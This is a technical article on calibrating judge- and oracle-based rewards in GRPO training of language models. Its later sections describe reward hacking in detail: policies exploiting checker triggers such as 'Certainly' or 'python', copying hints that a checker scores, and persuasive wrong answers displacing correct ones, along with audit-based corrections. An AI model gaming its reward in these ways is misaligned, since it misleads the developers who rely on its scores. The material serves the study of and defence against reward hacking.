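# Calibrating the reward with a judge or oracle model in GRPO training of language models

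## GRPO, judge models and oracles

Reinforcement learning is a standard late stage in training a language model. The model, called the policy, writes answers to prompts. A scorer gives each answer a score, called the reward, and an optimiser changes the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. An exact check can supply the reward for a sum or a computer program. For an essay or a proof in ordinary prose, the reward usually comes from a second language model, the judge, and the policy may then learn to raise the judge's score without writing better answers. Reward calibration means adjusting the scores to agree with a more trusted source, an oracle. The term "oracle-guided" covers a loose family of such methods rather than a single algorithm. Most of this work uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced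 for training a model on mathematics.

### One GRPO step

Algorithms of this type all train the policy to raise the expected reward, $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[R]$, where $\theta$ is the policy's parameters. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* that this quantity depends only on how probable the policy makes each answer and what reward the answer gets; calibration acts on the reward.

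A raw reward is a poor guide on its own, since 0.7 may be high for a hard prompt but low for an easy one. The optimiser therefore uses the advantage, which is an answer's reward minus the reward the policy usually gets on that prompt. GRPO's predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a separate network, the critic, to predict this usual reward. GRPO drops the critic, samples several answers to the same prompt, and uses their average reward as the baseline.

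So a step starts with a prompt $q$, for which the current policy writes a group of $G$ answers $o_1, \dots, o_G$. The scorer assigns rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. The algorithm subtracts the group mean from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$\hat A_i = (r_i - \mu)/\sigma.$$

Here $\mu = (r_1 + \dots + r_G)/G$ is the mean, and the variance $\sigma^2$ is the average of the squared distances $(r_1-\mu)^2, \dots, (r_G-\mu)^2$.

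Suppose three of eight answers are right, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.484, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.29 and each wrong one about −0.77. Every token (word or piece of a word) in an answer gets that answer's advantage, including tokens that had no effect on whether the answer was right.

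The update then raises the probability of tokens with positive advantage and lowers the rest, by maximising

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_i \frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_t \ell_{i,t}, \qquad \ell_{i,t} = \min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \rho'_{i,t}\hat A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{i,t},$$

averaged over prompts. Here $|o_i|$ is the answer's length in tokens, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of a token under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it. The number $\rho'_{i,t}$ is the same ratio confined to the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a common setting, a token in a good answer earns no further credit once its probability has grown by 20%, and a token in a bad answer earns none once its probability has shrunk by 20%. This clipping keeps one batch of answers from dragging the policy far.

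The last term, the KL penalty (for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two probability distributions lie apart), ties the policy to a frozen reference model, usually the policy as it stood when training began. *DeepSeekMath* estimates it token by token as

$$D_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1,$$

which is zero when the two models agree and positive otherwise. If the reference gives a token probability 0.2 and the policy gives it 0.4, the term comes to about 0.19. The coefficient $\beta$ sets its weight. Shao and colleagues used 64 answers per question and $\beta = 0.04$, and made a single update after each round of sampling. (With a single update $\rho$ is still 1, so the clip had nothing to cut.)

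Whether to keep the KL penalty depends on the source of the reward. Its original purpose was to keep the policy where a learned reward model is accurate. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argue that a rule-based checker is equally accurate everywhere, so they set $\beta$ to zero and save the reference model's memory. Wolfe, in *GRPO++*, a practitioner's overview, notes that developers of reasoning models often omit the penalty. The accuracy argument does not apply to a judge, which is itself a learned model and can be wrong about answers unlike those it has seen.

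For right-or-wrong rewards the size of the whole update has a neat closed form. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that if $k$ of the $G$ answers are right, the step (leaving clipping and the KL penalty aside) equals

$$g = \sigma\,(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G},$$

where $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ are the average directions in parameter space that would make the right and the wrong answers more probable. An evenly split group teaches most and a unanimous group teaches nothing. If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, a group is unanimous with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. For a problem that the policy solves 5% of the time, about two groups of eight in three are silent. On Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with measured solve rates, Bay and Yearick put the silent share at 44% for groups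 of eight.

### Dr. GRPO

Liu and colleagues found two biases in the formula above. Division by $\sigma$ gives extra weight to prompts on which almost all answers are right or almost all are wrong. Division by $|o_i|$ spreads an answer's penalty over its tokens, so a long wrong answer suffers less per token than a short one, and the policy drifts towards rambling when it is wrong. Their variant, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), removes both divisions and leaves

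$$\hat A_i = r_i - \mu.$$

In the example with three right answers out of eight, the advantages under Dr. GRPO become +0.625 and −0.375. By Bay and Yearick's formulas, the update scales with $\sigma$ under GRPO and with $\sigma^2$ under Dr. GRPO, so a group with one right answer in eight gets 66% of the weight of an evenly split group under GRPO and 44% under Dr. GRPO. When Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics, Dr. GRPO made wrong answers substantially shorter.

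The choice between GRPO and Dr. GRPO also matters for calibration. Adding the same constant to every score in a group doesn't change the advantages under either rule, because both subtract the group mean. Doubling every score doubles the advantages under Dr. GRPO but leaves them unchanged under GRPO, which also divides by $\sigma$. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) trains a policy on a judge's probabilities and uses the Dr. GRPO form so that the calibrated reward keeps its scale in the update.

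### Where the reward comes from

The cleanest source is an exact checker, which compares the final answer with a key for mathematics, runs tests for code, and verifies each step of a formal proof. Even these checks can be inexact, since a plain string comparison treats 1/2 and 0.5 as different answers. Wolfe describes pipelines that give the key to a language model and ask whether the final answer matches it.

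A learned reward model is a network trained on comparisons ("this answer is better than that one") to output a single score. The score is meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt. That is enough for GRPO, which only compares answers within a group, and the first GRPO run used a learned reward model. DeepSeek later avoided such models when it trained the reasoning model R1, citing reward hacking and cost.

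A judge is a general language model instructed to score, compare or rank answers. It may write a critique that ends in a score, or a program may read the probabilities it assigns to the words "correct" and "incorrect", which takes one pass through the network and no writing. Developers use judges chiefly because most tasks have no answer key. Agnihotri and Kapoor list proofs, partial credit, open-ended answers and most of alignment as examples. Judges also help with hard problems. If all eight answers in a group are wrong, a checker gives each a zero and the group provides no training signal, but a judge can still give credit for how far each attempt got. Judges are now part of post-training at the frontier. Agnihotri and Kapoor report that DeepSeek-V4 replaced scalar reward models with the policy itself, acting as a rubric-guided judge, and that Kimi K3 uses an agentic judge that writes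 a rubric and ranks answers in a tournament. Neither developer reports whether its judge's scores are calibrated.

A rubric breaks the judge's task into weighted criteria. In Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, the judge awards $s_j$ points out of a possible $w_j$ on each criterion, and the reward is the share of points earned:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j s_j}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

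An answer with 3 out of 3, 1 out of 2 and 0 out of 1 gets 4/6, or about 0.67. The team built questions and rubrics from roughly 100,000 scientific and technical documents and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with 64 prompts per step and 32 answers per prompt, or 2,048 judge calls per update. Only the judge saw the source passage. The trained policy also improved on four reasoning benchmarks unrelated to the documents, which is better evidence than its rubric score, since that score also came from a judge. Splitting a mark into criteria averages out the judge's independent errors, but not a mistake it makes on every criterion, such as rewarding a confident tone.

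### What "oracle" means

In this literature, an oracle is whatever scorer the researchers treat as the reference. It can be an answer key, a proof checker, a panel of people, a stronger model, or the same model given more information. In *OraclePhys*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) use one unchanging oracle in three roles. The oracle is a finite-element program that computes how far each storey of a steel frame drifts sideways under load. It serves as a teacher that writes rankings of the storeys for the policy to copy, a filter that selects good samples, and a judge that scores sampled rankings inside GRPO. They note that these roles amount to two uses, supplying answers and supplying scores.

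Their results also show a limit to what a more accurate reward can achieve. The oracle was exact throughout, so no correction of the reward could have helped. In the standard GRPO run, the exact reward rose from 0.80 to 0.93, while accuracy on held-out, taller frames barely changed. A tenfold higher learning rate raised accuracy on the main test from 0.66 to 0.76, though the gain across a larger pool of tests was not significant. A hundredfold higher rate reduced accuracy to 0.49, and the policy produced runaway answers.

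Other papers use different kinds of scorer as the oracle. *Oracle-RLAIF* (Shi, Glatt and colleagues, 2025) replaces the trained reward model with a stronger model that ranks the answers, and takes its rankings as ground truth. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, simulate an oracle function that gives the true utility of every answer, and train the reward model to match it. In *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025), the oracle is a small set of trusted labels, perhaps 5% of the data, used to adjust cheap judge scores. The method was built for comparing finished systems, but the idea of using a few good labels to correct many bad ones also applies to training. *OPPO* (2026) shows the policy model itself the true answer and has it rescore the tokens it has already written. A change in a token's probability gives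 information about whether the reasoning was on track. Older work on reward models used an oracle under another name. Gao and co-workers used a large "gold" reward model in place of human annotators and trained smaller proxy models on its preferences, as Coste and colleagues (2023) recount in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*.

A scorer called an oracle can still be wrong. If the reward agrees perfectly with a ranking model, the policy trained on it inherits that model's errors, and measuring success with the same oracle will not reveal them.

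Some methods with "oracle" in their description do something else altogether. Li, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations as Rollouts*, train video models with a method named OraRL, which appends the human annotation to the GRPO group as one more answer for the policy to learn from. The obvious way of doing this backfires. If the $n$ sampled answers have mean reward $\mu$ and the annotation has reward $r^*$, the group mean becomes

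$$\mu' = \mu + \frac{r^* - \mu}{n+1}.$$

If eight answers average 0.40 and an annotation with a reward of 1.0 is added to the group, the mean rises to about 0.47. An answer that scored 0.45, better than the policy's average, then has a negative advantage. OraRL therefore computes the baseline from the policy's own answers alone. *POLARIS* (2026) does the same when it adds a human-written story to each group of machine-written ones. Both methods give the policy something good to imitate, but they don't correct the scores of its own answers. In *POLARIS*, the same reward function scores the human and machine stories, so any flaw in that function remains.

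### Reward hacking and policy collapse

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the problem its first formal definition. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected reward of policy $\pi$ under the proxy that training uses, and $J_2(\pi)$ its expected reward under the true objective. The pair is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

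Moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. Their example is a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. If the proxy rewards only the attic, a robot that cleans the attic scores 1 and a robot that cleans the other two rooms scores 0, although the second earns twice the true reward. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is also incomplete, but it never reverses the true order if the robot either cleans a room or does not.

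Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, which includes every language model that samples its words, a proxy is unhackable only if it orders all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. Practically every judge is therefore hackable in this sense, so the definition cannot separate good judges from bad ones. In a training run, it matters more whether optimisation actually reaches a point where the judge's score rises and true reward falls. Reward hacking therefore usually means that the training reward keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw and colleagues (2024) use a stricter definition, which counts a run as hacking only if the optimised policy ends up with lower true reward than the base policy. A run whose true accuracy rises from 50% to 70% and then falls to 60% while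 the judge's score keeps climbing meets the usual definition but not the stricter one.

In policy collapse, the policy loses its variety or its ability and settles on degenerate behaviour. This often accompanies reward hacking. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, added a reward for brevity to a reward for correctness and asked the trained model for the remainder when $46^{925}$ is divided by 21. The correct answer is 4, but the model replied with only "1" in an answer template, using eight tokens. With a reward for fast code, policies wrote programs that exit immediately and solve nothing. Collapse can also occur without any exploit, as in the steel-frame run with the excessive learning rate. A common warning sign is a fall in entropy, the spread of the policy's probabilities over possible next tokens. Once nearly all the probability is on one token, the answers in a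 group come out alike, and GRPO has no differences between them to learn from.

### Calibration, with five answers

In the broad sense, calibrating a reward means making it match the oracle more closely, by any method. In the narrow sense, which comes from statistics, it means making a judge's scores match how often the answers are correct. For example, about 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 should be correct. Two measures of this are common in the literature.

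Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins by score, typically ten bins of equal width, and averages the gap between the mean score and the share of correct answers in each bin, weighted by the number of answers there:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{accuracy}_b - \mathrm{mean\ score}_b\big|.$$

The Brier score is the mean squared distance between each score $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

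$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2.$$

Lower is better for both. Suppose three hypothetical judges score five answers, three of which are correct. The first judge discriminates between answers, the second gives every answer 0.60, and the third gives every answer 0.95.

| Answer | Correct? | Discriminating judge | Always 0.60 | Always 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
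| 2 | yes | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 3 | yes | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 4 | no | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 5 | no | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| **ECE** | | 0.13 | 0 | 0.35 |
| **Brier** | | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.36 |

The judge that scores every answer 0.60 has the best ECE, because 60% of the answers are correct. It is useless as a reward because every answer in a GRPO group gets the same score, so all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing. The discriminating judge has a worse ECE, partly because five answers are far too few (a bin with a single answer can only have an accuracy of 0 or 1), yet its Brier score is about a tenth of the other's. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a judge gets the best expected score by reporting its true probability estimate. The Brier score also penalises a judge for failing to tell good answers from bad. Agnihotri and Kapoor report ECE but,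 for this reason, use proper scoring rules to choose between methods.

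## How a judge's errors reach the policy

### Errors at constant rates

The simplest judge accepts or rejects each answer, and the reward is 1 or 0. Such a judge accepts a wrong answer with probability $a$, its false-positive rate, and rejects a correct one with probability $b$, its false-negative rate. If the policy solves a prompt with probability $p$, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = (1-b)\,p + a\,(1-p) = a + (1-a-b)\,p.$$

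*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) uses this noise model. The constant $a$ is the same for every policy, and GRPO removes it by subtracting the group mean. That leaves correctness multiplied by $J = 1-a-b$ (Youden's index). With $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.1$, $J$ is 0.7, so a policy that raises its correctness from 0.30 to 0.40 gains 0.07 in expected reward instead of 0.10. As long as $a+b$ is below 1, errors weaken the signal without reversing it. At $J = 0$, the judge accepts right and wrong answers equally often, so the reward gives the policy no information about correctness. When $J$ is negative, the judge accepts wrong answers more often than right ones, and training makes the policy worse.

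Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turn this into an equation for how correctness changes during training. In their simplest model, with learning rate $\eta$ and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the judge's verdicts,

$$\dot p = \eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2.$$

Any positive $J$ drives $p$ towards 1, but a smaller $J$ does so more slowly. They conclude that noise that leaves $J$ positive slows learning but does not change the end result. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python with artificially corrupted rewards, training switched from improvement to decline at $J = 0$, as the equation predicts.

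Other experiments only partly support the slogan. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested it on small Qwen models with school arithmetic problems and found that using much more compute to generate extra answers per prompt did not recover the accuracy lost to noise. In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that when Lv and co-workers flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model lost less than four points on a mathematics test. A Llama model collapsed when 30% were flipped, even though $J$ is still 0.4 at that level.

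The KL penalty is one possible reason for a lasting loss of accuracy. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that, with the penalty, training on noisy rewards settles at a strictly lower accuracy, because a weaker reward does less to offset the penalty for moving away from the reference model. The size of this effect depends on $\beta$. Under Dr. GRPO's rule, the policy that best balances reward and penalty has the reference model's odds of a correct answer multiplied by $\exp(J/\beta)$. With $\beta = 0.04$, the exponent is 25 for a perfect judge and 12.5 for a judge with $J = 0.5$. Either is enough to make almost every answer correct on any problem the model can sometimes solve. At that setting, a large accuracy gap more likely comes from a limited training budget than from the penalty.

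Real judges' error rates vary widely. The two rows for MATH-500, a set of competition problems, come from Gupta and Joshi's review. El Mansouri and colleagues measured the rates in the other rows after converting each reward model's score to a yes or no.

| Judge | Task | $a$ | $b$ | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | MATH-500 | 0 | 0.104 | 0.90 |
| Language-model verifier | MATH-500 | 0.336 | 0.162 | 0.50 |
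| AceMath-7B-RM | School mathematics | 0.020 | 0.392 | 0.59 |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | School mathematics | 0.216 | 0.324 | 0.46 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Programming | 0.530 | 0.233 | 0.24 |

Every $J$ in the table is positive, so if error rates stayed constant during training, all five judges would be safe to train on, though training would be slow.

### What rescaling can change

Many judges give graded scores, and the obvious way to calibrate them is to stretch or shift the scale, so that $r' = mr + k$ with $m > 0$. GRPO, as noted earlier, ignores both changes:

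$$\frac{r'_i - \mu'}{\sigma'} = \frac{m\,(r_i - \mu)}{m\,\sigma} = \hat A_i.$$

Under Dr. GRPO the factor $m$ survives, but it changes only the size of the step.

Suppose a judge scores four answers 0.95, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.55. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.177, so the advantages are 1.13, 0.85, −0.85 and −1.13. If the judge is overconfident and a calibrator halves each score and adds 0.1, the scores become 0.575, 0.55, 0.40 and 0.375. These may match the true success rates far better, but the advantages don't change, so the policy learns what it would have learned without calibration.

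Suppose an oracle finds that the top answer is wrong and lowers its score from 0.95 to 0.10. The advantages become −1.53, 1.27, 0.22 and 0.04. The correction makes the top answer's advantage negative and changes the other three, because all four are calculated from the same mean. GRPO now slightly reinforces the two weakest answers, which it would otherwise have suppressed.

Calibration affects GRPO training only if it changes the order of answers within a group, their relative spacing, or the weight of one prompt against another. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to labelled answers, keeps the order but changes the spacing. A yes/no judge gives only two possible scores, so any adjustment that keeps acceptance above rejection, including Platt scaling, just rescales them, and GRPO cancels the rescaling.

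Li, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation* that GRPO works with an inaccurate reward model as long as the model ranks answers correctly, because normalisation cancels shared bias. Normalisation does cancel a shared offset, but correct ranking isn't enough. Suppose only the best of four answers is correct and the reward model scores them 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1. The ranking is correct, but the two middle answers, both wrong, get advantages of +0.56 and +0.24, so GRPO reinforces them. With an exact checker, each would have got an advantage of −0.58. The team evaluated its trained models with the same reward model it had used in training, so its results do not test the claim.

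Even when a judge's error rates are constant, its errors change how much weight prompts get relative to one another. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that noise multiplies GRPO's expected gradient on a prompt by $J\sigma/\tilde\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true correctness and $\tilde\sigma$ is that of the judge's verdicts. With $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.1$, a prompt that the policy solves half the time keeps 70% of its gradient, while one that it solves 5% of the time keeps only 36%. Under Dr. GRPO, both prompts keep 70%.

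Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, recount a proof by Davis and Recht that GRPO in effect maximises an arcsine transform of the expected reward. For yes/no rewards, this curve is steepest near 0 and 1, so GRPO gives very hard prompts extra weight, which Dr. GRPO removes. False positives raise the expected reward on hard prompts and move them onto a flatter part of the curve, where they get less of this extra weight.

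### Correcting with estimated error rates

Someone who knows $a$ and $b$ can undo their average effect by replacing each verdict with

$$\hat r = \frac{r - a}{1-a-b}.$$

With $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.1$, an acceptance becomes 1.14 and a rejection becomes −0.29, so the reward averages exactly 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The formula comes from earlier work on training classifiers with mislabelled data. It rescales the reward with $m = 1/J$ and $k = -a/J$, so standard GRPO cancels it completely. El Mansouri and colleagues point this out and propose two ways to avoid the cancellation.

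One option is to use Dr. GRPO, where the correction remains as a factor of $1/J$ on every advantage. To estimate the error rates, the team set aside 20% of the training questions, corrupted half of the correct answers by changing numbers or inserting bugs, and counted the reward model's mistakes. On school mathematics, the correction raised a 1-billion-parameter Llama model's score from 52.5% to 59.2% with one reward model and from 64.0% to 68.5% with another. On programming tasks, the gains were 1.5 points for a Qwen model and 0.1 for the Llama model.

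By the rescaling result, these gains can only come from a larger step. Leaving the reward alone, dividing the learning rate by $J$ and multiplying $\beta$ by $J$ would give the same update. One of the team's results with artificial noise fits this explanation. At $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.2$, the corrected Llama model reached 71.0%, while a run with perfect rewards reached 65.7%. Merely restoring the clean signal would not explain a five-point gain over that run, but a larger step could if the clean run's settings made its steps too small. The team suggests that the correction may act as a regulariser. An uncorrected run with the learning rate and $\beta$ adjusted to match would settle whether the larger step explains the gain.

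The other method keeps GRPO's division but replaces the judge's standard deviation with $\sqrt{Z}$, an estimate of the standard deviation that exact rewards would have had. This passes the rescaling test because it changes the weight between prompts. In the example above, it would scale the gradient back up by a factor of 2.8 on the hard prompt and 1.4 on the even one. However, the estimate is unreliable in small groups. With $a = 0.2$, $b = 0.1$ and one acceptance among eight answers, $Z$ is −0.09, which is impossible for a variance, so the algorithm substitutes a small positive floor. A smaller floor gives this group more weight, even though its single acceptance is quite likely a mistake, since false positives alone would produce an average of 1.6 acceptances in eight.

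The reported gains from $\sqrt Z$ are hard to distinguish from chance. The team also ran GRPO with the plain correction, which should leave every advantage unchanged. Accuracy still went from 76.5% to 72.8% with one reward model and from 72.4% to 73.1% with the other. The team takes the drop as evidence that the plain correction does harm, but it looks more like variation between runs, because the updates with and without that correction are algebraically identical. The full correction gained 2.7 and 2.8 points, less than the 3.7-point drop.

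In *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and Liu (2025) derive two corrections of this kind. The "backward" correction needs both the false-positive and false-negative rates, while the "forward" correction needs only the false-negative rate, which a small verifier can estimate during training by rechecking about 10% of the rejected answers. Gupta and Joshi report that the corrections act after group normalisation, which would otherwise cancel them. They also report that, with real verifiers, the corrections add 1.2 to 2.8 points over a rule-based reward. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) describe the correction as effectively a change in learning rate.

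All these methods assume that a judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is right. Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction failed, even with the true error rates, when Zhu and Kang built wrong answer keys from a model's own mistakes. A formula that uses only the verdict cannot reward a correct answer more than a wrong one that the judge also accepted.

### Errors the policy can choose

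A judge's false-positive rate is an average over the wrong answers a policy gives, and training changes which ones it gives. Suppose a policy gives three kinds of answer to a prompt. Correct answers make up 30% of its output, and the judge accepts them with probability 0.90. Ordinary wrong answers make up 65% and pass with probability 0.20. Persuasive wrong answers make up 5% but pass with probability 0.95.

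Let each share grow in proportion to $\exp(T \times \text{acceptance})$, where $T$ measures the amount of optimisation, with the shares rescaled to add to 1.

| $T$ | Correct | Ordinary wrong | Persuasive wrong | Judge's average score | False-positive rate | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| 7 | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 36 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
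| 100 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 | −0.05 |

At the start the judge looks good, with a $J$ of 0.65. Training first removes the ordinary wrong answers, which raises accuracy to about 0.80. By then nearly all the remaining wrong answers are persuasive ones, so although the judge hasn't changed, its false-positive rate has risen to 0.90 and its $J$ has fallen to zero. Accuracy peaks when $J$ reaches zero, as Rad and colleagues' threshold implies, and then falls to 0.04 while the judge's average score continues to rise.

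The exponential rule is the multiplicative-weights update, which Rad and colleagues derive for a step with a KL term. In their model of plain GRPO, the probability of rare answers grows more slowly, so $T$ should not be read as a number of training steps.

Egashira and colleagues produced similar effects in real training runs. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract decimals, and built specific faults into an exact checker. Random errors and consistent false negatives, even extreme ones, only delayed learning. For example, when the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic.

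Consistent false positives did lasting damage, and how much depended on what the policy had to do to trigger them. In one run, the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly". The model learned to open with that word but kept reasoning mostly correctly, and Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy levelled off at 64%, compared with 86% with a clean checker. When the trigger was "python", the model wrote Python-like code followed by an invented output, and accuracy fell to 0.6%.

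To predict which triggers are dangerous, the team defined a trigger's conditional advantage as the average true advantage of the answers that contain it,

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{i \in S_t} A^*_i,$$

where $S_t$ is the set of answers containing trigger $t$ and $A^*_i$ is the advantage under an exact checker. Common triggers with negative $C(t)$ led to collapse, and common ones with positive $C(t)$ to a plateau. Rare triggers with negative $C(t)$ mostly died out before the policy could exploit them.

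The initial false-positive rate was a poor predictor of final accuracy. In another test, the checker accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the true value on either side, and training reached a plateau. When the team limited the accepted errors to one side, either overestimates or underestimates, the initial error rate fell but the final accuracy was worse. The one-sided error pushed the policy's answers steadily in one direction.

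### When hacks and correct answers earn the same reward

In the three-answer example, persuasive answers win because the judge accepts them slightly more often than correct ones. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that wrong answers can win without being accepted more often. It studies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains on automatic checks. It uses a fixed yes/no checker that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones, called hacks. Let $P$ be the probability that an answer is accepted and $q$ the share of accepted answers that are hacks. The probability that an answer is correct is then $P(1-q)$, but the reward depends only on $P$.

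Their analysis replaces training steps with gradient flow, a continuous, noise-free ascent on expected reward. Along this flow, acceptance rises while correctness falls whenever

$$P\,\dot q > (1-q)\,\dot P.$$

The left side is the correctness lost as hacks make up more of the accepted answers, and the right side is the correctness gained from a higher acceptance rate. If $P = 0.70$ and $q = 0.50$, and both rise by 0.01, correctness falls from 0.350 to 0.348.

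A further proposition gives the condition under which $q$ grows. Write $\bar s_G$, $\bar s_H$ and $\bar s_N$ for the average directions in parameter space that make correct answers, hacks and rejected answers more probable. The hacked share grows exactly when

$$(\bar s_H - \bar s_G)\cdot(\bar s_G - \bar s_N) + q\,\lVert \bar s_H - \bar s_G\rVert^2 > 0.$$

The first term, which the authors call leakage, can be positive or negative. It is positive when the change that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct answers. The other term, hack bias, is never negative and grows with $q$, because frequent hacks contribute more to the gradient. In the simplest case, with one prompt and one possible answer of each kind, the hacked share grows whenever the hack is already more likely than the correct answer. Rad and colleagues find the same effect among correct solutions,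 where GRPO concentrates on whichever was most likely at the start.

Moya and colleagues then ask whether a developer could notice and fix the problem using only the training record, meaning every prompt, answer, verdict and gradient. They prove that no method can guarantee this. They compare two worlds with the same checker, where accepted answers that are correct in one world are hacks in the other, and vice versa. Training depends only on the checker's verdicts, so both worlds produce identical records. Any test for hacks that uses only the record therefore gives the same result in both worlds, even if one has no hacks. In the swapped worlds, any guess about whether an accepted answer is a hack is right in one and wrong in the other, and any adjustment that suppresses hacks in one suppresses correct answers in the other.

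This applies to the KL penalty too. If the policy's divergence from the reference model is $K$, the probability of a hack can differ from the reference model's by at most $\sqrt{K/2}$, or 0.1 for $K = 0.02$. The penalty thus limits how much hacking can increase, but does not tend to reduce it. The proofs rule out a guarantee that covers every possible assignment of right and wrong. A developer who knows something about the task can exclude some assignments, and a monitor may then succeed.

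Extra information can come from audits, which reveal whether selected accepted answers are truly correct. The obvious correction is to move the parameters against the gradient of the audited hacks' probability. Because all answers share parameters, this can also suppress correct ones. Moya and colleagues therefore remove the part of the correction that would alter acceptance. If $g$ is the gradient of acceptance and $h$ the gradient of the audited hacks' probability, the projected correction is

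$$u = -\lambda\Big(h - \frac{g\cdot h}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\,g\Big),$$

where $\lambda$ sets its strength. Acceptance then grows at the same instantaneous rate as before, so any probability that the correction takes from hacks goes to correct answers. The authors call the result selective control: hacks become less likely and correct answers more likely. Their theorem guarantees it when the audits cover all the hacks that the policy produces and the correction outweighs the checker's push towards them. Partial audits can also work if the audited hacks point in roughly the same direction as the rest.

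They tested this with GRPO on a half-billion-parameter Qwen model. Each prompt contained a table of rules for replacing digits, six digits to replace, and a hint in which only the last two digits were right. The checker scored only the last two digits of the model's answer, so copying the hint earned full reward. They first trained the model on a mixture of 30% correct solutions, 30% copied hints and 40% rejected answers, then ran GRPO for 20 rounds of 16 answers each, without a KL penalty. The results below are percentages of answers to test prompts, averaged over five runs per method.

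| Method | Accepted answers audited | Accepted | Correct | Hacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | – | 69.5 | 30.5 | 39.1 |
| GRPO | none | 99.4 | 2.2 | 97.2 |
| GRPO with unprojected correction | all | 99.7 | 98.4 | 1.2 |
| GRPO with projected correction | all | 98.9 | 97.2 | 1.7 |
| GRPO with unprojected correction | one in four | 99.5 | 96.1 | 3.4 |
| GRPO with projected correction | one in four | 99.5 | 95.2 | 4.4 |

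Acceptance rose and correctness fell in all five plain GRPO runs. The same happened with a different starting mixture that had 40% copied hints, where acceptance rose from 80.5% to 98.8% and correctness fell from 31.2% to 0.5%. Both starting models already produced more hacks than correct answers, and in the simplest case this is the condition under which hacks displace correct answers.

Auditing one in four accepted answers, about 72 per run, was enough to reverse the outcome. The projection mattered less than the theory might suggest. With it, correctness on the prompts used to track training reached 85% after five rounds, compared with 66% without it, but the unprojected correction finished slightly higher at every level of auditing. The runs also don't show that a special correction is necessary. This checker never rejects a correct answer, so auditing every accepted answer identifies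 all the correct ones, and the natural comparison would be ordinary GRPO with rewards set to zero for the hacks found by the audits.

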